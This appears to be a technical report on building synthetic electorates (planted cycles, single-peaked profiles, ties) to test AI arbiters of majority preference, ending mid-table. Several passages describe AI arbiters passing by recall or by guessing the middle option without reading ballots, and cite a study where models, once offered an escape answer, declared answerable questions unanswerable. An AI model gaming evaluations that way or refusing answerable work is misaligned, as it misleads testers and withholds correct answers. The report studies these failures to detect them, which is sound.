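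Boehmer and colleagues advise using several models rather than one. Researchers might aim to cover as wide a range of elections as possible, to imitate a particular kind of real election, or to stay broadly realistic. For broad realism, Boehmer and colleagues suggest Mallows models, urn models with little imitation, and Euclidean models with several dimensions. *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes* (2026) compares simulated elections with real ones and finds the urn model more realistic than earlier research had suggested. But it also finds many real elections unlike any that the standard models produce.

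These models produce varied electorates, but a tester also needs electorates with cycles. An ordinary Mallows model is a poor source of them. For any φ below 1, each voter is more likely than not to agree with the central ranking on any given pair, so with enough voters the majorities almost always reproduce that ranking.

Mixing several Mallows groups can produce a majority cycle. Suppose three equal groups have the central rankings a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b. Each majority in the cycle has two-thirds of the vote when φ is 0, and an expected share of about 57.5% when φ is 0.2. At 0.2, the cycle therefore survives in a large electorate even though all six rankings appear on the ballots. This design is a suggestion that combines published components, and it is probably the best compromise between a controlled cycle and believable disagreement.

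### Cycles built from ratings

Cyclic data can also come from ratings of real text. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI rated language models' responses for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They kept prompts that had at least three responses rated on several criteria, then searched for triples in which switching between criteria would produce a cycle.

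For instance, response A might have a higher honesty rating than B, B a higher helpfulness rating than C, and C a higher honesty rating than A. Zhang and colleagues labelled the higher-rated response in each comparison as preferred. They used different combinations of criteria to make four datasets with between 216 and 363 examples each.

They then trained two kinds of model to predict the labels. A model that gives each response a single score got between 50.0% and 62.9% right, while one that represents each response by several numbers got 100% on every dataset. The test comparisons were not used in training but came from the same data, so the perfect scores mainly show that the second model can represent cycles. The single-score model can get at most two of the three pairs in a cyclic triple right. If the test covered every pair, its highest possible score would be 66.7%, so its results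 were closer to its limit than they appear.

The cycles in these datasets come from changing the criterion between comparisons, not from what a majority wants. In the example, ranking the responses by honesty gives C, A, B, and the cycle appears only because B and C are compared on helpfulness instead. If honesty and helpfulness were two voters, they would disagree about B and C, and the pair would tie. In the three-bloc electorate, all 100 people vote on every pair and answer the same question each time.

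An arbiter may therefore be right to refuse to call the UltraFeedback example a cycle, and might reasonably ask which criterion counts. The responses could still serve as realistic options in a test of majorities. A tester would need to find three responses that one criterion ranks A, B, C, another ranks B, C, A, and a third ranks C, A, B, and then create a bloc of voters for each criterion. The cycle would then come from voters with different priorities, and the tester could count their votes.

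### Guarding against memory and error

Many introductions to voting theory illustrate a cycle with the same three voters, who rank the options A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Harrison-Trainor's paper opens with this example. It may appear hundreds of times in a language model's training data, so the model could give the right answer without comparing any ballots. The three-bloc electorate has the same structure, so it is useful for explaining the test but poorly suited to running it.

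The best defence against recall is a near copy of the textbook example with a different answer. If the third voter ranks A, C, B instead, A beats both B and C, and B beats C, so there is no cycle. An arbiter that recognises the layout and repeats the famous paradox will report a cycle that doesn't exist. Extra options and blocs of uneven size also make recall less useful.

Relabelling the options also helps detect an arbiter that always answers "a beats b, b beats c, c beats a". Three of the six ways to assign the labels a, b and c to three options reverse the direction of the cycle, so this arbiter would be wrong on every pair in half of the versions. The tester should translate the answers back to the original labels before comparing them, since a faithful arbiter's answers will then match.

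Some evidence suggests that labels and order affect AI systems. Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, trained small neural networks to imitate voting rules. The networks picked the right winners with high accuracy, but often changed their answer when the same ballots belonged to different voters. The paper also describes an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which language models acted as voters. Their votes seemed to depend on the order of the options and on each voter's ID number. Neither experiment tested an arbiter of the kind described here, but both give good reason to ask again with the ballots and the list of options shuffled. Shuffling also separates McGarvey's paired ballots, which would otherwise reveal how the tester built the profile.

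Each of these changes can introduce a mistake into the answer key. A program should therefore compute the key from the final ballots, exactly as they appear in the prompt, rather than from the majorities the tester intended to plant. If the computed key doesn't match the intended majorities, the profile is faulty. For questions about voting rules, the program also needs a rule for breaking ties. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues fix an order of priority among the options and include it in each election, so that every set of ballots has exactly one winner.

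## Single-peaked electorates, in which majorities cannot cycle

To test whether an arbiter reports cycles that don't exist, a tester can use the acyclic twins of planted profiles or an electorate in which majority preferences can't form a cycle. Voters in such an electorate have *single-peaked* preferences, meaning the options lie on a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite on either side. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives the examples of a parliament setting a tax rate and housemates setting a thermostat.

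### Which rankings qualify

Suppose a council must choose an income tax rate of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50%. A voter whose favourite is 20% could rank the rates 20, 30, 10, 40, 50. They couldn't put 40 second, because 30 is closer to their favourite on the same side. The definition only restricts the order of options on the same side of the favourite, so the ranking 20, 30, 40, 50, 10 is also allowed, even though 10 is nearer to 20 than 50 is.

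Equivalently, a ranking is single-peaked if, among any three options, the one in the middle of the line is never ranked last. The three-bloc electorate fails this test on every possible line, because whichever of a, b and c is in the middle, one of the blocs ranks it last.

Lackner and Lackner (2015), in *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences*, count the single-peaked rankings by filling in a ballot from the bottom. Last place must go to one end of the line, here 10 or 50, and each place above it must go to one end of what remains. There are two choices for every place except first place, which goes to the only option left, so 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 of the 120 possible rankings are single-peaked. With m options, the number is 2^(m−1).

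Of the 16 rankings, six put 30% first, four put 20% first, four put 40% first, and one each puts 10% and 50% first. A voter whose favourite is at one end must rank the other options in order of their distance from it.

Random ballots are almost never all single-peaked along the same line. If seven voters each rank five options at random, the chance that such a line exists is below one in 20,000. The tester therefore has to generate single-peaked electorates deliberately.

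### Black's theorem

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority preferences form a ranking if the number of voters is odd, every voter ranks all the options without ties, and all the ballots are single-peaked on the same line. The top option is the favourite of the *median voter*, who is in the middle when voters are ordered by where their favourites fall on the line.

The proof starts with the median voter's favourite, x. Any option below x loses to it, because the median voter and everyone further up the line prefer x, and together they are more than half the electorate. Any option above x also loses, by the same argument applied to the median voter and everyone further down the line. So x is the Condorcet winner. If the tester deletes x from every ballot, the ballots are still single-peaked on the shortened line, and the new median voter's favourite beats every other remaining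 option. Repeating this step produces the whole ranking.

Elkind and colleagues also give a proof by contradiction. If c beats a and a beats b, at least one voter belongs to both majorities and so ranks b last of the three. In a cycle, the same argument shows that each of the three options is ranked last by at least one voter. But no single-peaked voter can rank the option in the middle of the line last.

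With an even number of voters, some pairs can tie, but strict majorities still can't cycle. Majorities can cycle when ballots are incomplete. *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates* (2019) gives an example in which the ballots could all be single-peaked once the gaps were filled in.

Here is a council of seven voters:

| Voter | Ranking of tax rates (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 |
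| 2 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 |
| 3 | 20, 10, 30, 40, 50 |
| 4 | 20, 30, 40, 10, 50 |
| 5 | 30, 20, 10, 40, 50 |
| 6 | 40, 30, 50, 20, 10 |
| 7 | 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 |

In ascending order, the seven voters' favourite rates are 10, 10, 20, 20, 30, 40 and 50%. The median is 20%, which makes it the Condorcet winner. With 20% removed, the favourites are 10, 10, 10, 30, 30, 40 and 50%, so the new median, 30%, ranks second. Four voters like 10% best of the three remaining rates, so it ranks third. Finally, 40% beats 50% by six votes to one, and the full majority ranking is 20, 30, 10, 40, 50.

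None of the seven voters submitted that ranking. The majority ranking is always single-peaked on the same line, but it doesn't have to match anyone's ballot. An arbiter that copied a median voter's ballot would name the right winner but could still get other pairs wrong. Voter 4, for example, prefers 40% to 10%, while the majority prefers 10% to 40%. Averaging the voters' favourites would pick the wrong winner, because the average is just under 26%, which is closest to 30%, and 30% loses to 20%.

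### What these profiles can catch

This council's ballots contain no majority cycle for an arbiter to find or hide, so the arbiter introduced any cycle it reports. Single-peaked profiles therefore isolate the incoherence that an arbiter adds.

An arbiter can also be wrong without producing a cycle. Three of the council's ten contests are decided by 4 votes to 3: 20 over 30, 30 over 10, and 10 over 40. Each of these pairs is adjacent in the majority ranking, so an arbiter that misreads only one of them still gives a consistent ranking. If it misreads the first two, it reports a cycle in which 30 beats 20, 20 beats 10, and 10 beats 30. The test also needs populations with planted cycles, because an arbiter that forces every population into a ranking would never report a false cycle on a single-peaked electorate.

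Asking only for the winner is a weaker test. Conitzer (2014) points out in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* that the voters' first choices are enough to identify the winner, so an arbiter could ignore four-fifths of the council's table and still answer correctly. The order of 10% and 40%, however, depends on the voters' lower choices.

### Two ways to draw the ballots

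Researchers generate single-peaked ballots in two main ways. Both usually begin by putting the options on a line in random order.

The *uniform* method gives every single-peaked ranking the same chance. Walsh (2015), in *Generating Single Peaked Votes*, does this by tossing a coin to decide which of the two options at the ends of the line to rank last, then repeating the toss for the remaining options.

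The *random-peak* method, which Conitzer used in his experiments, builds each ranking from the top down. It picks a favourite, with every option equally likely, then moves outwards, tossing a coin each time to decide whether the next option comes from the left or the right. When one side runs out, options from the other side fill the remaining places.

The two methods produce quite different electorates. With five tax rates, the ranking 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 has a 1 in 16 chance under the uniform method and a 1 in 5 chance under random peak. The uniform method favours the middle, so it also produces wider majorities. These are the expected margins, as a share of all voters:

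| Contest | Uniform | Random peak |
|---|---|---|
| 30 over 20 | 37.5% | 20% |
| 30 over 10 | 75% | 40% |
| 20 over 10 | 87.5% | 60% |
| 20 over 40 | 0% | 0% |

Random-peak profiles should be harder for an arbiter that makes counting errors, because a smaller miscount can reverse a majority. If an arbiter adds more cycles on them, the tester should compare contests with similar margins before looking for another explanation. In the last row, the rates 20% and 40% mirror each other on the line, so only chance separates them under either method. The same is true of 10% and 50%. With 101 voters, the typical margin in these contests is about ten votes.

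The gap between the methods widens with more options. With eleven options, about 25% of voters rank the middle one first under the uniform method, compared with 9% under random peak. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) finds that uniform ballots cluster around a central ranking, much as in the Mallows model, while random-peak elections closely resemble those with voters and options at random points on a line. The election guide by Boehmer and colleagues recommends using both methods, because studies that did so tended to get qualitatively different elections from each.

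### From no cycles to some

Few real electorates are perfectly single-peaked. In a political election, for example, some voters may care more about a candidate's charisma than about the candidate's position on the left–right line. A tester can imitate this by starting with a single-peaked profile and replacing a known share of the ballots. Increasing that share produces a series of profiles that starts without cycles and can be made to include some.

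The choice of replacement ballots matters more than their number. *Partial single-peakedness* (Feld and Grofman, 1986) shows that one ballot can be enough to create a cycle. Suppose that, of 101 voters, 50 rank a, b, c, another 50 rank b, c, a, and the last ranks c, a, b. Only the last ballot fails to be single-peaked on the line a, b, c, but the majorities cycle, since a beats b by 51 to 50, b beats c by 100 to 1, and c beats a by 51 to 50.

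Random replacements usually have much less effect, because opposite rankings turn up about equally often and cancel out. Suppose 1,000 single-peaked voters prefer one option to another by 60% to 40%, a margin of 200 votes. Adding 9,000 voters with random ballots will typically shift that margin by about 95 votes. Feld and Grofman use this reasoning to explain earlier simulations by Richard Niemi, in which majorities were more likely to form a ranking as the single-peaked share or the electorate grew. A series with random replacements may therefore stay free of cycles until very few of the original ballots are left.

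For a more useful series, the tester can choose replacements that push towards a cycle. Suppose 60 voters rank a, b, c and 41 rank b, c, a, and the tester changes ballots in the larger group to c, a, b. Option a always beats b by 60 to 41, but the other two contests change:

| Ballots replaced | Votes for c against a | Votes for b against c | Majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41–60 | 101–0 | Ranking a, b, c |
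| 9 | 50–51 | 92–9 | Ranking a, b, c |
| 10 | 51–50 | 91–10 | Cycle |
| 50 | 91–10 | 51–50 | Cycle |
| 51 | 92–9 | 50–51 | Ranking c, a, b |

The cycle appears at the tenth replacement and disappears at the fifty-first. A tester who assumed that more replacements meant more incoherence would mark the last row wrongly, so a program must recompute the majority relation for every profile in the series. Random replacements also require this, since two profiles with the same share of replaced ballots can have different majorities.

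The number of replacements also doesn't reliably measure how far a profile is from being single-peaked, because a replacement may happen to fit the line, as 13% of random rankings of five options do, and 67% of random rankings of three. A better measure is the number of *mavericks*, which *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2012) defines as the smallest number of voters whose removal makes the profile single-peaked on some line. In the table, there are 10 mavericks after ten replacements and 10 after fifty. There are none after all 60, because the remaining ballots are single-peaked with c in the middle.

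Researchers can also disturb every ballot slightly instead of replacing a few completely. *Expected Frequency Matrices of Elections* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2022) does this by drawing a single-peaked ranking for each voter and then adding Mallows noise. An ordinary Mallows model came closer than this one to all but twenty of 165 elections drawn from real data. Near-single-peaked profiles therefore work better as a controlled series than as a model of how people usually vote.

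### Guessing the middle option

A serious objection to using tax rates in a test like this is that an arbiter that sees the options 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% may guess that the middle one wins, and will often be right. With seven voters, 30% is the Condorcet winner about 71% of the time under the uniform method and 42% under random peak. With 101 voters, 30% wins almost every time under the uniform method and about 96% of the time under random peak.

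An arbiter could extend this guess to every pair by ignoring the ballots, always preferring the rate closer to 30%, and picking arbitrarily between rates that are equally close. In a large electorate generated by either method, it would still look accurate and coherent, because it would get about nine of the ten pairs right on average and never report a cycle.

An arbiter can use the line legitimately by ordering the voters' favourites along it and taking the median. This is a correct way to find the winner, and it requires reading the ballots. The tester needs to distinguish this method from a guess based on the option names.

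One control hides the line by replacing the tax rates with neutral labels and listing them in shuffled order. The arbiter may still be able to reconstruct the line, since only the options at its two ends can come last on a ballot, and Elkind and colleagues describe a fast algorithm for recovering the rest. But this requires reading the ballots, so it isn't a shortcut.

The tester can also give the arbiter the same ballots twice, once with the tax rates visible and once with neutral labels. The margins are identical, so they can't explain a difference in accuracy. Better results with visible rates could mean that the arbiter is guessing, or that the familiar order helps it count.

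Off-centre medians help distinguish these explanations. The tester first chooses the winner, say 20%, and makes it one voter's favourite. Half of the other voters get favourites at or below 20%, and the other half get favourites at or above it. Coin tosses fill in the rest of each ballot, as in the random-peak method. An arbiter that guesses will keep answering 30%, but there is no reason to expect that mistake from one that merely counts better with a visible line.

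If each of the five rates wins equally often across the test, an arbiter that always answers 30% is right only 20% of the time. But 10% or 50% can win only if more than half the voters rank it first, which makes those profiles unusually easy. Profiles won by 20% or 40% give a fairer comparison with those won by 30%.

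## Exact ties and indifference

If an odd number of voters each rank every option without ties, they cannot split evenly between any two options. Using only such electorates would make a test easier to score but would leave out cases where the ballots favor neither option. Prompts and answer keys often use one word, such as "tie" or "neutral", for several of these cases that call for different answers.

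### Five situations that look like a tie

| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
| Indifferent voter | One ballot ranks a and b equal |
| Missing comparison | One ballot ranks a and leaves b out |
| Evenly split vote | 50 voters prefer a to b, and 50 prefer b to a |
| Equal scores under a rule | a and b both get 102 Borda points |
| Arbiter that declines to answer | 67 of 100 voters prefer a to b, but the arbiter replies "it depends" |

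If all 100 voters are indifferent between a and b, the margin is zero, as it is when they split 50–50. "Tie" is the right report in both cases. But choosing a would disappoint half the voters in the split group and none in the indifferent group, so the tester should record the votes on each side as well as the margin.

A tied pair is also different from equal scores. No pair ties in the three-bloc electorate, yet Copeland's rule gives all three options the same score. Conversely, if one voter ranks a, b, c and another ranks b, c, a, they split evenly on a and b, but Borda gives b three points and a two.

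Missing comparisons matter when they could change which option most voters prefer. Suppose 52 of 100 voters prefer a to b, 30 prefer b to a, and 18 left one of them unranked. Option a has a majority whatever those 18 prefer. If the count is 45 to 30 with 25 missing, either option could be ahead, so the ballots don't show which one most voters prefer. Calling this a tie would be wrong because it assumes how the missing votes would fall. The tester can avoid the problem by asking only about recorded votes, or by stating that unranked options count as last.

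An arbiter may decline to answer even when the ballots are clear, so a refusal is different from a reported tie. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offered 24 language models two neutral answers, "Equal Preference" and "Depends", in questions about the models' own preferences. When models stated their preferences directly, they gave one of these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. The paper counts both as neutral, which suits its purpose, but in a test of arbiters the same count would combine correctly reported ties with refusals.

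*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) describes a user who is indifferent between two kinds of option and uses that description in three tasks: reporting the stated preference, picking one option, and choosing from a menu that includes indifference. A tester could use the same tasks with an evenly split electorate to distinguish arbiters that don't recognize the tie from those that recognize it but pick a side when told to.

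### How forced choices create cycles

Take the two voters who rank a, b, c and b, c, a. Both prefer b to c, but they split on a against b and on a against c. Suppose an arbiter has to name a winner for every pair and tosses a fair coin for each tie. There are four equally likely results:

| Coin for a and b | Coin for a and c | Report, with b over c |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | Ranking a, b, c |
| a | c | Cycle: a over b, b over c, c over a |
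| b | a | Ranking b, a, c |
| b | c | Ranking b, c, a |

One time in four, the arbiter reports a cycle that isn't there. It may have read both ballots perfectly.

This electorate's preferences weren't fully coherent even before the coin tosses. In a ranking, if a ties with both b and c, then b and c must also tie, and here they don't. Livson and Prokopenko give a simple test that compares a with b, b with c, and c with a. The results fit a ranking only if all three are ties, or if at least one favours the first-named option and at least one favours the second. Here the results are a tie, a win for the first-named option and another tie, so they fail the test. The coin tosses therefore turn a mild incoherence into a full cycle a quarter of the time. Otherwise they produce a ranking, which hides the incoherence.

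Forced choices can also produce incoherent answers from coherent preferences. If one voter ranks a, b, c and the other ranks c, b, a, every pair ties, which is a coherent three-way tie. Two of the eight possible results of the coin tosses are cycles, so the risk is again one in four. When every pair is tied, the arbiter's answers fail to form a ranking 62.5% of the time with four options and 88% of the time with five. A tie between two options in an otherwise clear ranking is harmless, since either result of the toss still gives a ranking.

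Real arbiters may break ties systematically rather than at random. One that always picks the option named first would report the false cycle every time if the questions were "a or b?", "b or c?" and "c or a?", but never if the last question were "a or c?". *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that forced choices can also produce systematic preferences. When GPT-4o compared the value of human lives in different countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, its answers formed a hierarchy of countries, but it consistently valued the lives equally when the scale had a neutral midpoint.

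Research on language models that judge other models' answers also links ties to incoherence. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites a finding that ties drive 85–90% of transitivity violations in such judgments. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were least consistent when the three models it was comparing performed about equally well, though GPT-3.5-Turbo didn't show this pattern. This evidence is only indirect, because two answers of similar quality aren't an exact tie.

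Allowing "tie" as an answer removes the need for coin tosses but creates more ways to be incoherent. Three pairs with three possible answers each give 27 patterns, of which 13 are rankings with or without ties. The other 14 are two full cycles, six patterns with one tie, and six with two ties, like the two-voter example. *TrustJudge* (2025), which studies inconsistency in language-model judges, counts all 14 as violations. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) counts the minimum number of answers that would have to change to produce a ranking with ties allowed, which is one in the two-voter example.

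Both would penalize an arbiter that reported the two-voter electorate correctly, as would any measure that scores only coherence. The problem can grow with more options. According to *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017), at most two of the four triples among four options can be inconsistent without ties, but all four can be inconsistent when ties are allowed. Two voters who rank the options a > b > c > d and c > d > a > b produce four inconsistent triples, because they agree on a over b and c over d but split on every other pair.

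### Ways to score a tie

A *set-valued key* lists every acceptable answer, so if a and b tie, it accepts either. This is fair to an arbiter that has to choose, but it doesn't show whether the arbiter detected the tie. It also gives full marks to all four reports in the coin-toss table, including the false cycle, because each answer is acceptable on its own. A tester who forces choices should count cycles that include a tied pair separately from other cycles.

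The arbiter can also return a set of answers. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares asking raters for one answer with asking for every answer they consider reasonable, and shows that a forced choice captures less information when more than one answer is reasonable. An arbiter that returns both a and b avoids inventing a preference between them, but it might mean either that the vote is even or that it can't tell which option is ahead.

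A *three-way answer* (first option, second option or tie) removes much of that ambiguity and is probably the best default for pairwise reports. But an arbiter can do well by overusing "tie" if the test contains many ties. The format also penalizes calling a 51–49 vote a tie as much as calling a 90–10 vote a tie.

An *announced tie-breaking order* gives each question a single right answer, and suits tasks that need one winner. If the majorities already form a ranking with ties, breaking the ties in a fixed order always leaves a ranking, but otherwise it may not. In the two-voter example, the priority order c, a, b puts a over b and c over a, which creates the false cycle in the official key, although the other five orders avoid it. With an announced order, the answers also don't show whether the arbiter detected the tie, and an alphabetical order rewards an arbiter that simply favours whatever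 comes first.

The announced rule must cover ties among any number of options. Xia (2020), in *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?*, points out that Alabama's 2019 code has the sheriff draw lots when the top two candidates for a county office tie, but that the code doesn't mention ties among three or more.

For questions about voting rules, the tester can give *credit for any member of the winning set*. This avoids penalising an arbiter for an arbitrary choice, but it makes a question worthless when every answer is correct, as with the three blocs under Copeland's rule. Overlap scoring, which gives credit for naming a set that shares a member with the winning set, is looser still. With either method, the tester should report how often a random guess would succeed.

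### Accuracy that counts ties

Researchers in machine translation have faced a similar scoring problem. They check automatic quality scores against those of human experts, who often give two translations the same score. In one English–German dataset, 53% of pairs tied. Older measures gave no credit for predicting those ties. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, proposed a simple alternative:

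accuracy = (pairs ordered correctly + ties reported correctly) ÷ all pairs

In one example, experts score six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One automatic method gives the same scores but swaps the last two, so it gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. It ranks the four tied translations, so it gets all six pairs among them wrong. Three of the older measures give the second method a perfect score. The new measure, which is the share of pairs a method gets right, gives the first method 93% and the second 60%.

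The same formula works for an arbiter that gives three-way answers, with the ballots in place of the experts, but it still needs a check against overuse of "tie". On the English–German data, a dummy method that called every pair a tie got 53.4%, while the best real method got only 60.5%. Deutsch and colleagues therefore also calculate precision, the share of reported ties that are real, and recall, the share of real ties that the method reports. An arbiter that always answers "tie" has perfect recall, but its precision equals only the share of pairs that really tie.

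Many automatic methods return decimals and almost never give two translations exactly the same score. To compare these methods fairly, Deutsch and colleagues added *tie calibration*, which counts two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold chosen by a program to give the highest accuracy. *MetaMetrics-MT* (2024) reports results on this measure from the following year's WMT shared task, a regular competition in the field.

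Calibration could help with arbiters that return a score for each option or an estimate of each vote share. But the best threshold for calling a tie in one dataset may not suit another. On Chinese–English translations, the threshold didn't carry over between two years in which 23% and 41% of pairs tied. Calibration would also hide whether an arbiter can tell a 50–50 vote from a 51–49 one, even when the recorded ballots show which it was.

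Thresholds pose a more serious problem for a test of coherence, because they can make a coherent ranking incoherent. Suppose an arbiter scores three options 1, 2 and 3, and gaps below a threshold slightly above 1 count as ties. The first option ties with the second, and the second with the third, but the third still beats the first. This is the same incoherent pattern as in the two-voter electorate, except that the scoring method created it. The tester should measure incoherence before calibrating, or avoid the threshold by asking for three-way answers.

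### Do language models notice when there is no answer?

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) compared how models handle questions that the given preferences settle (*determined*) and questions they leave open (*undetermined*). On undetermined questions, a model got credit only for saying there was no definite answer. The paper tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Newer models have since surpassed all four, so the exact failure rates may be out of date.

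One task asked which of two bundles a person would prefer. If someone ranks four items a, b, c, d, the ranking doesn't show whether they would rather have a and d or b and c. When one bundle was clearly better, the models were right every time in 11 of 12 combinations of model and ballot type, and 85% of the time in the other. When the ranking wasn't enough to tell which bundle the person would prefer, no model recognised this more than 20% of the time. The models nearly always chose the bundle containing the single best item, even when the other bundle had 20 items.

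The models rarely mentioned that this was an assumption. Hosseini and colleagues rescored one set of answers to give credit for stating it, and accuracy rose by at most 17 percentage points. The models also made other unstated assumptions about incomplete ballots, such as putting unranked options in alphabetical order. When asked how many people preferred one option to another, they often counted people who had ranked the first but not the second.

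That counting task is the closest to an arbiter's job, and the models often got it wrong even when every ballot was complete. With 50 people ranking 50 options, some of them tied, GPT-5.2 gave the exact count 80% of the time, Gemini 70%, Claude 30% and gpt-oss-120b never. With 100 of each, the best result was Gemini's 50%. Excluding gpt-oss-120b, the wrong answers were off by about one to four votes on average. Errors that small don't change the outcome when the majority is large, but an error of one vote is enough to turn an exact tie into a majority.

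Another task concerned ties within one person's ranking. For example, if someone's third to sixth choices are tied, is a particular one of those four in their top five? GPT-5.2 answered "uncertain" 63% of the time, Claude 40%, gpt-oss-120b 30% and Gemini never. When another version of the prompt allowed only yes or no, all four models said yes at least 90% of the time, which is more evidence that models don't split evenly between the possible answers when there is a tie.

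### The effect of offering a way out

Would it help to offer "there is not enough information" as an answer? The researchers tried this in a task with 150 statements, each saying that one option was preferred to another. The model had to say which of two options was preferred. Sometimes a chain of statements linked the two, and sometimes nothing did. The table shows the share of correct answers:

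| Model | No answer exists: free reply | No answer exists: option offered | Answer exists: free reply | Answer exists: option offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

All four models recognised every unanswerable question once they had the option to say so. But Claude then failed to answer two-thirds of the questions it had got right before. GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, which had often missed the longer chains anyway, got slightly worse. Only Gemini improved without losing accuracy on answerable questions. A test with only unanswerable questions would not have revealed that models were declaring answerable questions unanswerable.

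Warnings had a similar effect. In the bundle task, a general warning not to assume an answer raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on undetermined questions from 0% to 80%, but lowered its accuracy on determined ones from 100% to 43%. Worked examples helped most models with the kind of gap they illustrated, but barely helped with a different kind.

Hosseini and colleagues also set problems that may have no solution, such as pairing up two groups so that no two people would be willing to leave their partners for each other. The strictest version of this can be impossible when people's preferences contain ties. When allowed to return an empty answer, gpt-oss-120b correctly rejected 97% of the impossible cases with 30 people on each side. But it also failed to give a valid pairing in any of the possible cases, so the 97% is little evidence that it could tell possible cases from impossible ones. Without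 permission to return an empty answer, GPT-5.2 never explicitly said that an impossible case had no solution in 180 attempts across three kinds of problem.

The format of the option matters too. When the models had to choose from a list of proposed solutions, they never picked "none of the above" wrongly, but they picked it too rarely. When it was the correct answer, GPT-5.2 picked it 61% of the time and Claude 3%.

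On determined preference questions, letting the models write and run code fixed the mistakes caused by input size. It didn't help with undetermined bundle and ranking questions, because the models wrote their assumptions into the program, and every answer was wrong. Code also helped with the matching and house-exchange problems, where GPT-5.2 and Claude solved nearly all the small cases, mostly by trying every possibility. That approach stopped working as the problems grew. With 50 people on each side, GPT-5.2 got none of the solvable matching problems right and only 10% of the impossible ones.

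None of these tasks required finding a majority relation or the winner under a voting rule, so the results don't show how often an arbiter would mishandle a tied election. But they are a good reason to offer "tie" and "cannot be determined" as separate answers. If complete ballots split evenly, the result is a tie, and an arbiter that answers "cannot be determined" is wrong. Each unanswerable question also needs an answerable twin, just as each planted cycle needs an acyclic one.

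### How often elections tie

To see how common ties are in practice, Xia applied nine voting rules to 307 profiles of complete rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. A profile counted as tied if the rule gave more than one winner.

| Rule | Tied profiles |
|---|---|
| Borda | 1.6% |
| Copeland | 2.6% |
| Plurality | 4.6% |
| Maximin, Schulze and ranked pairs | 6.8% each |
| Instant runoff | 7.5% |
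| Coombs | 10.4% |
| Veto | 31.3% |

Maximin, Schulze and ranked pairs all use the sizes of the pairwise majorities. Coombs works like instant runoff but removes the option with the most last places, and veto elects the option with the fewest last places. Veto often ties, mainly because some profiles have more options than voters. If a profile has at least two more options than voters, at least two options have no last places and tie for the win.

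In simulations with random ballots, four options and up to 200 voters, ties stayed common under Copeland but became rarer under the other rules as the electorate grew, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of voters. Real preferences probably produce fewer Copeland ties because they more often have a Condorcet winner, which always wins outright under that rule. Xia warns against drawing conclusions about presidential elections from these figures, and some of the profiles don't come from elections.

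Borda's 1.6% is five profiles out of 307, too few to measure how an arbiter handles ties. With rates this low, a tester will usually have to construct ties by leaving pairs out of McGarvey's recipe. Adding one voter with a complete ranking then breaks every tie by a single vote, which gives a nearly identical electorate with a different answer key.

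## Profiles drawn from surveys and real elections

Constructed electorates let a tester control every majority and tie, but an arbiter that handles them well may still fail on real people's preferences. Although data about real people is plentiful, most opinion surveys record only which answer each person picked, not how they would rank the others.

### What GlobalOpinionQA contains

GlobalOpinionQA is a collection of survey results for comparing language models with national opinion. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, compiled it at the AI company Anthropic from 2,556 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 2,203 come from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from Wave 7 of the World Values Survey, an academic project that questions people around the world about their beliefs.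 For each question and country, the researchers calculated:

share of an answer = respondents in the country who chose it ÷ respondents in the country who answered the question

They wanted to know whose opinions a model's answers most resemble, and shares are enough for that. Anthropic lists four columns in the published file: the question, the answer options, the shares for each country and the source survey. One row of Anthropic's *llm global opinions* is about Germany's influence on decisions in the European Union. Here are three of its eight countries:

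| Country | Too much | Too little | About right | Don't know or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 21% | 7% | 69% | 3% |
| Germany | 13.1% | 30.3% | 52.5% | 4.0% |
| Spain | 53% | 3% | 43% | 1% |

Germany's shares are exactly 13/99, 30/99, 52/99 and 4/99. The compilers probably started with whole percentages that added up to 99 and rescaled them. If so, rounding alone could create or hide a lead of less than a percentage point.

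Some recent work uses a smaller, processed version. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 2,088 questions and 28,763 pairs of one question and one country, covering 131 countries. The average question therefore has results from about 14 countries. The version comes from *Modular Pluralism* (2024), which calls the pairs "survey questions" and so makes the set sound almost 14 times larger than it is.

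A related collection, SubPOP, covers groups within the United States. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) assembled it from 3,362 questions in two long-running American surveys for *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*. It also records the share of each group that chose each answer.

### What answer shares leave open

The three-bloc electorate and its altered version had the same first choices but different majorities, and survey results can hide the same kind of difference. If a third of a population chooses each of a, b and c, at least two patterns are possible:

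| | First third | Second third | Last third | Majorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | a, b, c | b, c, a | c, a, b | Cycle: a over b, b over c, c over a |
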